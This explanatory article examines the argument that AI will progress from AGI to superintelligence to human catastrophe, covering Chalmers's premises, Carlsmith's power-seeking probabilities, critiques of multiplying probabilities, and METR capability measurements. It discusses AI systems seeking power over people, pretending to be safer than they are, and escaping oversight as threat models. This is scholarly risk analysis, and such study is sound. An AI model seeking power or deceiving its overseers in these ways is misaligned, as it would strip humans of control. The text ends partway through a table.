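# The argument that AI will pass from AGI to superintelligence to human catastrophe, and the objection that its later steps are speculative

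## The stages of AI and what critics call speculative

Some researchers, and now some heads of AI companies, expect artificial intelligence to develop in a particular order. First, AI becomes as capable as people across most intellectual work. It then helps to build better AI, which speeds up progress and leads to machines far more capable than any person. In the pessimistic version, humanity then loses control of its future or dies out. The core of this argument is more than sixty years old. Critics usually reply that its later stages are speculative because nobody has seen them and the predicted order rests on assumptions rather than evidence.

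People on both sides use the names of the stages loosely, and some of the disagreement comes from that.

### The terms

AI is called narrow when it performs well on only a limited range of tasks, even if it outperforms the best humans at them. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Another is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AlphaFold above the world's top scientists at this task.

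Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. That is close to what the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel meant when they popularised the term in the early 2000s, but other definitions require much more. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind put both definitions on one scale, where Legg's corresponds roughly to the 50th percentile of skilled adults and OpenAI's to the 99th. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists an even stricter definition, which requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Most people would call that superintelligence. So two people can agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. This matters more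 now that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes his company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. AlphaFold does not qualify because it covers only one domain, and a system that merely equalled a good professional in every domain would not qualify either. Most writers follow the definition of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguishes several forms of superintelligence, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* describes. A system could think like a human but faster, it could be vastly smarter in quality, or it could combine many smaller intelligences, none of which needs to be exceptional on its own.

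Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), uses the term for everything from cases where humans still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it. By that definition the process has already begun, since developers use AI to write code for new AI systems and have used it to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices. The definition also covers OpenAI's "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Other people reserve the term for a loop that runs with minimal human guidance. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, the industry had not yet achieved that in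 August 2026, as humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing.

An intelligence explosion is a sharp AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It is one possible result of recursive self-improvement, which Ord defines broadly enough to include cases where the gains quickly fade. A laboratory whose AI makes its researchers somewhat faster already has recursive self-improvement, but whether an explosion follows depends on later rounds of improvement.

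### Where the sequence came from

Alan Turing described the beginning and end of this argument in 1951. He predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should eventually expect them to take control. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) credits the British mathematician Irving John Good with first describing the mechanism of an intelligence explosion, in 1959.

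Good (1962) soon set out a version with stages in a collection called *The Scientist Speculates*. He proposed to start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and a small percentage more would buy a baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. The argument depends heavily on the guess about costs. Good thought the gap between an ordinary infant and Newton was very small compared with the gap between a lizard and an infant, so a machine that reached the human range would not stay in it for long.

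Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the widely quoted version three years later. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good wrote "unquestionably" even though the paper's title presents its ideas as speculations.

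Good's paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He thought the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the modern worry is about what happens if the machine is not that docile.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If people could build a machine equal to a human, he saw "little doubt" that they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. Greater intelligence would then drive ever faster progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. He called this the Singularity and listed physical extinction among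 its possible results. But his sequence had more possible starting points than the one people argue about today. Besides AI, he thought that large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, credits it with doing much to spread the idea that AI more capable than humans might take over the world and destroy humanity. Bostrom's own wording was sometimes much more careful than Good's. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) summarised the sequence by saying that AI at a roughly human level *could* create a higher intelligence,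 which *could* in turn create a higher one, and that this *might* produce growth well beyond human ability and *perhaps* an accelerating rate of growth.

### Two lists of levels

Laboratories have drawn up their own lists of stages, for a different purpose. Morris and colleagues published Google DeepMind's list in November 2023. They rate a system on performance (how it compares with skilled adults at a task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard). A system's overall rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. For example, they rated ChatGPT, as of September 2023, "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" as a general system. A separate scale covers autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent.

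OpenAI's list became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reproduced an internal document. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording and reports that OpenAI's leaders had told staff their systems were at level 1 and close to level 2.

| Level | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Narrow system that Google DeepMind places at this level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chatbots: conversational language | Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program |
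| 2 | Reasoners: human-level problem-solving | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3 | Agents: systems that can take actions | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4 | Innovators: AI that can aid in invention | Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5 | Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization | Superhuman: outperforms all humans (for a general system, this is superintelligence) | AlphaFold |

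The levels in each row share only a number. Google DeepMind ranks AI by its performance relative to people, while OpenAI lists five different kinds of ability. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that OpenAI's list mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, so a reader cannot tell whether AGI is level 4, level 5 or an unlisted level 6. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized Google DeepMind's scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five grades of generality instead.

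The numbered levels in Google DeepMind's framework classify AI systems and do not forecast their progress, just as the hurricane scale ranks storms from 1 to 5 without predicting that a Category 2 storm will become a Category 5. The definition of "Expert" sets out what a general system must do to earn that label, but gives no reason why an Expert system should lead to a Virtuoso one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise describes the framework as a structured space in which to locate systems, with no single threshold. Morris and colleagues comment once on movement between levels, saying that progress may be nonlinear and that the ability to learn new skills may particularly speed it up. That is a hypothesis about causes, and it needs evidence that the table of levels does not provide.

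The lists also disagree on the order of the stages. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts "Self-Improving AI" at level 2, below "Baby AGI" and full AGI, whereas Good's machine surpasses people before it starts to design its successors. The forum post on OpenAI's levels also challenges their order, using human examples. Many people act as capable agents but cannot solve problems at a doctoral level, and organisations that employ no PhDs run grocery stores and taxi companies. An AI system might therefore reach level 3 without level 2, or level 5 without level 4.

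Unlike a list of stages, Good's argument names a cause. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that is good enough at intellectual tasks can do it. This claim could be false, or the effect could be real but too weak to produce an intelligence explosion. Evidence about whether OpenAI's levels come in a particular order, or whether systems are climbing them, does not by itself weaken or support the argument.

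### Four meanings of "speculative"

The word "speculative" covers at least four complaints, and a claim can be open to some of them but not others. For example, nobody has observed the solar eclipse due in 2090, and astronomers know of it only by inference, but no one thinks it improbable.

Sometimes "speculative" means only that something has not happened yet. Salim, an AI researcher, argued in October 2024 that the best general systems were still "Emerging" on Google DeepMind's scale, so superintelligence was some distance off and not a short-term worry. She did think that safe superintelligence was feasible. Models have improved a lot since then, and her rating may well be out of date. But nobody has yet shown a system that outperforms every human across the board, and people are still involved in AI self-improvement.

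Another complaint is that the evidence is indirect. Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity. Recent authors use equations instead. Ord, who thinks that recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, objects that their models often track how efficiently AI uses its computing power, and so show an explosion in the quantity of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. He allows that such a model may give something like a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself smarter, but he finds that a model of an actual *intelligence* explosion is still missing.

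A much stronger charge is that nobody could ever test the prediction. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) come close to making it in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, where they complain that there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI and that the ambiguity fuels subjective claims. But they then propose a framework, with tests of ten cognitive faculties and a comparison group of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They therefore treat AGI as hard to test for at present, but not as untestable. Some of the difficulty may be permanent, though. Morris and colleagues note that a tester can show that a system is *not* AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that a system *is* AGI takes an ever-growing stock of tasks and a pass mark, which they hesitated to set. Superintelligence is even harder to test for, because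 a percentile of human performance cannot show how far a system exceeds the best human.

Finally, a critic may mean that the prediction is improbable. Vinge named two such critics, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against the practicality of machine minds. He conceded that if they were right, the Singularity might never come. Their arguments challenge the first stage, while other critics accept that stage but doubt that the next would follow quickly. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people, most of them AI researchers or participants in AI conferences, to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing *every* human in most professions would follow. The median answer among the 170 who replied was 10% within two years and 75%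 within thirty. Among the most-cited AI authors, of whom only 29 replied, the medians were 5% and 50%. The typical respondent therefore thought this step was unlikely within two years but likely within thirty, so a critic who calls the sequence improbable needs to specify whether they doubt only a fast transition or also a slow one.

Each complaint also bears differently on different parts of the sequence, which has four steps:

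1. from present systems to AGI;
2. from AGI to AI that improves itself, with or without an explosion;
3. from faster AI progress to superintelligence, and to real power in the world;
4. from that power to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

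## The argument written out as premises

A critic who rejects this sequence as speculative has to reject at least one of its steps. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote part of it out as numbered premises so that opponents could see which one they would have to deny and what denying it would commit them to. He conceded that he was speculating, but he thought people could reason about speculative outcomes with some rigour.

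Chalmers's premises end at superintelligence. Later writers added premises that lead from there to catastrophe and assigned a probability to each one. This led to a dispute over whether multiplying a long chain of probabilities gives a useful answer.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is his name for superintelligence, and he suggests that it should exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. In slightly simplified wording, the argument runs:

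1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI exists, AI+ will exist.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, AI++ will exist.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

Premise 1 is that there will be AI, premise 2 is that AI will lead to AI+, and premise 3 is that AI+ will lead to AI++. The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Anyone who denies the conclusion must therefore deny at least one premise, and they may be right to, since a valid argument can have false premises.

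In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a person could accept the whole argument and still expect superintelligence to be two hundred years away. He chose these limits to keep his claim conservative, and it is much weaker than forecasts of superintelligence within a few years of AGI.

Every line also includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a loss of interest in AI, or a deliberate ban could each do that. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because, if it covered anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. If AI research becomes too hard, that is not a defeater, because then nobody has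 the capacity and one of the premises is false.

The proviso sets aside defeaters such as a war or a ban, which Chalmers thinks nothing within AI research itself can rule out. His conclusion is therefore about what people and machines will become able to do, and predicting what they will do requires a separate estimate of how likely the defeaters are.

He supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should eventually manage it too. For the second he relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because although it produces human-level intelligence, getting better at it wouldn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software might not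 qualify either, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning probably does, since researchers who reached human level that way could then improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

The third premise is Good's claim that machines will design better machines. Chalmers spells it out with a chain of systems. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. The argument then needs two claims:

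- Whenever a system AIₙ in the chain exists, it will, absent defeaters, create a system AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ.
- Enough steps of size δ add up to AI++.

The first claim applies to AI₁, which creates AI₂, then to AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on until the chain reaches superintelligence. The claim depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

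Suppose that each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator, and that superintelligence means 100 times the starting level. The systems reach that level in 49 generations. Now suppose that a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. Every system still builds a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The argument therefore requires both that each system can build a better one and that the gains stay large enough for long enough.

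Chalmers points out that the gains need not stay large forever, because the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Thorstad (2022) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that even this weaker claim lacks support, since Chalmers's only evidence against diminishing returns is a comparison between Turing and an average person.

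Another difficulty is that "10% more intelligent" requires a scale of intelligence. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence. He also offers a version that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires an ability that amplifies itself, and a link between that ability and whatever else people care about. Programming is one example, because better programmers can write programs that program even better. The ability to do science might well grow along with programming ability, but the link is much less clear for wisdom or happiness.

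Chalmers lists two dangerous abilities, creating weapons and taking over the world, among the capacities that matter to people. He says that most capacities of this kind do not amplify themselves. They would grow explosively only if they were closely enough linked to a capacity that does.

Even then, none of the four numbered lines mentions harm. Chalmers includes an end to poverty, a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion, and he discusses how to get a good outcome separately from the argument. Someone could be certain of AI++ and expect a good or a bad outcome. An argument for catastrophe needs premises about what the machines would try to do, whether they would have the power to do it and whether people could stop them.

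### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, supplied premises of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He puts less weight than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement, and the systems he describes do not have to be superintelligent. They must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A person who rejects Chalmers's third premise can therefore still accept all six of Carlsmith's.

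He set a deadline of 2070 so that he and many of his readers would live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Each probability in the table below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column gives the running product of the probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
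| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
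| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that involve power-seeking AI but do not fit every premise.

The two estimates of 40% are the lowest, so they could rise the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build an APS system that would avoid seeking power in all circumstances. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he thinks this might not be so hard. Training strongly against visible power-seeking could help a lot, and ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. A system could pretend to be safer than it is, but he regards that as a fairly specific behaviour, and developers will be watching for it.

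On premise 5, he stresses that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the loss of all human power. He still puts the probability at 40% rather than lower because a world that had suffered so much damage from AI would already have failed to respond adequately to earlier warnings.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that AI will become capable enough cannot explain the whole change. If premise 1 were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the product would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Making premise 2 certain as well would bring it to 9.9%. Getting above 10% also requires assigning higher probabilities to the later premises, or giving more weight to disasters the list omits.

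### How much the total moves

Products of this kind are very sensitive to their inputs. If each of the six premises had a probability of 90%, the product would be 53%. At 70% each it would be 12%, and at 50% each it would be 1.6%. Two people could agree that every premise is more likely than not and still give the conclusion probabilities that differ by a factor of more than four.

Carlsmith tested his estimate in this way. He got about 1% with low but plausible figures for the premises and about 40% with high ones. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. He calls his numbers unstable and gives them mainly so that others can say where they disagree.

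The numbers are useful for finding which disagreements matter. Carlsmith is 95% sure that losing all power would be a catastrophe for humanity, and raising that to 100% changes the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 80% each changes it to 21%. Two people whose estimates are 5% and 20% could therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to build powerful AI that does not seek power and whether people could contain the failures. Arguing about when AGI will arrive would not settle either question.

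### The dispute over multiplying

Critics often complain that arguments like Carlsmith's depend on too many things going wrong. Even if six claims each sound nearly certain, the chance that all of them are true may be little better than one half. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) claims that people tend not to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. A detailed story about the future may then seem much more likely than it is.

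Carlsmith shares some of this worry. He says his argument feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this type generally turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed beforehand. He adds that the people he talks to most about AI risk mostly worry about it already. He tried to adjust his figures for both doubts, though he admits he could do so only vaguely.

Other writers think that chains like this usually make the final probability too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, using Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination as his example. The forecaster Nate Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to pass, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump then passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction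 markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 74%.

Yudkowsky thinks Silver pictured the later stages without first imagining that Trump had won the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone had thought, and so more likely to survive a fifth. *Multiple stage fallacy*, another version of the piece, allows that a low probability may have been reasonable at the start, since Trump surprised many people. The mistake was to think that his chance of surviving each later stage would still be 50% after he had won the earlier ones.

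This does not make multiplication wrong. For any three claims A, B and C, it is a theorem of probability that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

People go wrong when they use P(B) where the formula needs P(B given A). An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose present AI methods will either keep working well beyond human level or run into a serious obstacle, and the two seem equally likely.

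| Claim | If methods keep working | If there is an obstacle | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: AI comes to match human AI researchers | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B: A system like that could design a much better successor | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| C: The successor could do the same again | 80% | 20% | 50% |

Multiplying the averages gives 60% × 50% × 50%, or 15%, which is too low because the truth of an early claim makes the later ones more likely. If A is true, the probability that the methods keep working rises from 50% to 75%, because A is three times as likely if they do. This raises the probability of B from 50% to 65%. If B is also true, the probability of C rises to 75%. The correct total is 60% × 65% × 75%, or about 29%.

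Conditioning on earlier premises can also lower the probability of a later one. Carlsmith expects that early failures in weak systems might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. If so, evidence that AI systems seek power could make them less likely to eventually gain much of it. The later probabilities therefore have to be worked out one by one and can't be corrected just by raising them all.

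A second problem is that people hesitate to give extreme probabilities. Suppose someone never gives any claim a probability above 90%. If a rival splits a claim that is certain into ten steps, this person will give each step 90%, multiply the ten figures, and conclude that the claim is about 35% likely. Adding more steps would lower the result further.

Carlsmith knew of this objection and tried shorter versions of his argument. One has three premises: that people can build APS systems (65%), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and that the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. This match supports the original estimate less than it seems to, because Carlsmith deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions and says he had grown used to thinking in terms of the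 original six premises. A better check would be to give the long and short versions to different people.

The third problem is that the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. Somebody might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might slip into use although no one found it attractive to deploy. AI that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith accepts this, and so he treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070. The full calculation has two parts:

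P(catastrophe) = P(all the premises are true) × P(catastrophe if they are) + P(some premise is false) × P(catastrophe if one is).

Carlsmith's six premises together give a 5.1% chance of catastrophe. He would add a percentage point or two for cases where a premise fails, which implies only a 1% or 2% chance of catastrophe in those cases. A reader who thinks there are many other routes to the same disaster would put that chance much higher. At 10%, for example, the total would be nearly 15%, even with Carlsmith's six numbers unchanged.

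In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, another AI researcher, praised the report as clear and well reasoned. He accepted Carlsmith's conclusion that the risk by 2070 is at least 5%, but called that number much too low as an estimate.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used multiple-stage reasoning and advised his readers not to use it either. He singled out a breakdown by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chances that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), described the post more modestly, as an account of one way to get predictive modelling wrong. That reading is more defensible, because showing that one method is prone to bias does not show that another is better. Carlsmith also points out that some outcomes do depend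 on many conditions, and that squeezing an argument into one or two premises can hide them.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake. A person who wants an outcome to look likely can list many separate ways it could happen and give each a small probability that is slightly too high. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one happens. If the right figure for each is 1%, the chance is under 10%. Most people could not confidently say whether an unfamiliar route deserves 5% or 1%. So anyone who rejects Carlsmith's 5% because there are other routes to catastrophe should expect to be asked how they estimated the probabilities of those routes.

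### Starting from survival

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with an argument that has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of the premises must be false, and they describe four main ways that could happen.

The first premise fails if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough (a "technical plateau") or if humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). The second premise fails if powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity ("alignment") or if people can reliably detect and disable those that would try ("oversight"). In Chalmers's terms, a ban is a defeater, while a scientific barrier makes one of his premises false.

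The result is a version of the "Swiss cheese" model of accident prevention. Each survival story is a layer of protection with holes in it, like a slice of cheese, and disaster happens only if it passes through a hole in every layer. Calculating the probability of disaster requires estimating how likely each layer is to work *if all the earlier ones have failed*. Cappelen and colleagues explain this with a castaway to whom two companies might each send a boat. The second boat makes a difference only if the first company hasn't sent one, so the estimate for the second company is the chance that it sends a boat when the first does not. The probability of disaster is the chance that neither company sends a boat.

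They raise a difficulty for each story:

- **Technical plateau:** AI has been improving quickly, and a great deal of talent and money is going into improving it further.
- **Cultural plateau:** AI development is a race, so a ban would need the whole world to agree even though each country has a reason to carry on.
- **Alignment:** AI systems and people may want the same scarce resources, and people plan to keep the systems under control, which gives the two sides grounds for conflict.
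- **Oversight:** the more powerful the systems become, the more reliable the safeguards must be, and there are limits to how reliable anyone can make them.

The purpose is partly to shift the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues note that when someone describes how AI could destroy humanity, the natural reaction is to call the story speculative. But a person who expects humanity to survive also relies on assumptions about the future, and may never have examined them. For example, a critic who is confident that superintelligence will never arrive is predicting a technical plateau, and that prediction needs evidence too. This is a fair point against someone who moves from "nobody has shown this" to "this will not happen", but it has less force against someone who divides their confidence among several survival stories or says they do not know.

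Carlsmith also wrote his three-premise argument in a positive form. He gave a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070. If somebody can, he gave a 65% chance that safe ones will not be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. If they are much harder, he gave an 80% chance that the dangerous ones still will not disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Together these give a 95% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, the same answer as before. Both methods multiply a chain of conditional probabilities, but they differ in what people have to imagine and in how possibilities that nobody thought of affect the result.

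Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. How much confidence that takes depends on what counts as significant. If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of saving humanity when the earlier ones have failed, the risk of destruction is about 6%. To bring it down to 1%, an optimist needs about 68% for each story, and to bring it down to 0.1%, about 82%. None of these figures is outlandish taken alone, but they are hard to defend because each one assumes that the earlier stories have failed. The figure for oversight, for example, must be the chance that oversight saves humanity when AI has become extremely powerful, no ban has held and the systems already have dangerous goals.

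The time span matters too. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive AI for a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's deadline is 2070. A shortage of training data, or the need for a new AI architecture, might well delay dangerous systems for decades. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these obstacles are little evidence that progress will stop for millennia. A fifty-year ban would count as a success by 2070 but a failure over their longer period. The two plateau stories therefore look weak under their method partly because of the period they chose, although they think their challenges could also apply to shorter periods.

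The survival method is most likely to leave out ways of surviving that nobody has listed. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that debates about AI risk usually start from humanity's survival, whereas this approach starts from its destruction and looks for ways out. Any future that is not on the list then counts as a disaster by default. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a possible future with many superhuman AI systems, where the ones with good goals might restrain the others. Humans would not oversee the systems, so the case does not fit neatly into any of the four stories.

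Dung concludes that the survival method gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe and the traditional method a lower bound, and he recommends using both. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle and are happy to add his example as a fifth story, but they doubt they have missed much. They compare their method to judging whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but if the friend stays away, the reason will probably be on it.

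The comparison assumes a lot of relevant experience. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside machines more capable than itself. Carlsmith worries that predictions of this type tend to fail in ways nobody had discussed, and that worry applies equally to a list of stories about how humanity survives.

The two bounds also cover different events, so they can't be combined without adjustment. Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power before 2070. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a future in which AI holds political control and leaves people largely free in their personal lives. The bounds could bracket the true probability only if they were about the same event over the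 same period, and each holds only if the probabilities used to calculate it are right.

The layers may also fail together. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four stories as structurally independent, but competition between developers threatens more than one layer. It makes a ban hard to agree on, and Carlsmith thinks it also pushes developers to release systems they have not made safe. If four layers each fail half the time, independently, all of them fail about 6% of the time. If one common cause makes them all fail together, the figure is 50%. Estimating each layer's chance of failure on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed would allow for this, but people often forget to do so, as they do with Carlsmith's premises. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no idea which layers will hold should give a higher probability of disaster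 than the model first suggests, because of the way the layers are related.

If someone has no idea whether the premises are true, the choice of list of premises may determine their estimate. Suppose they give 50% to every question they cannot answer. If the only question is whether AI will destroy humanity, they say 50%. With the same knowledge, they get 25% from the two premises of Cappelen and colleagues, about 6% from the four survival stories, and 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises.

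## From present systems to AGI

All of these lists start by assuming that people will build extremely capable machines, which is also the first of the argument's four steps. Far more data supports this step, from present systems to AGI, than the other three.

People who think AGI is close usually take a test on which AI scores have risen for years and extend the trend until it passes the human level. This argument works only if scores keep rising and the test measures what AGI requires. Many critics accept the first assumption, at least for a few more years, but dispute the second.

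### How METR measures progress

Researchers learn little from an ordinary benchmark's percentage score once models approach 100%, and they can't compare it with a score on another benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay professionals to attempt the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple notation, the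 curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is one hour and k is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, and it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds.

A one-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies among one-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task may take much less time for someone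 who already knows the code.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
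| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

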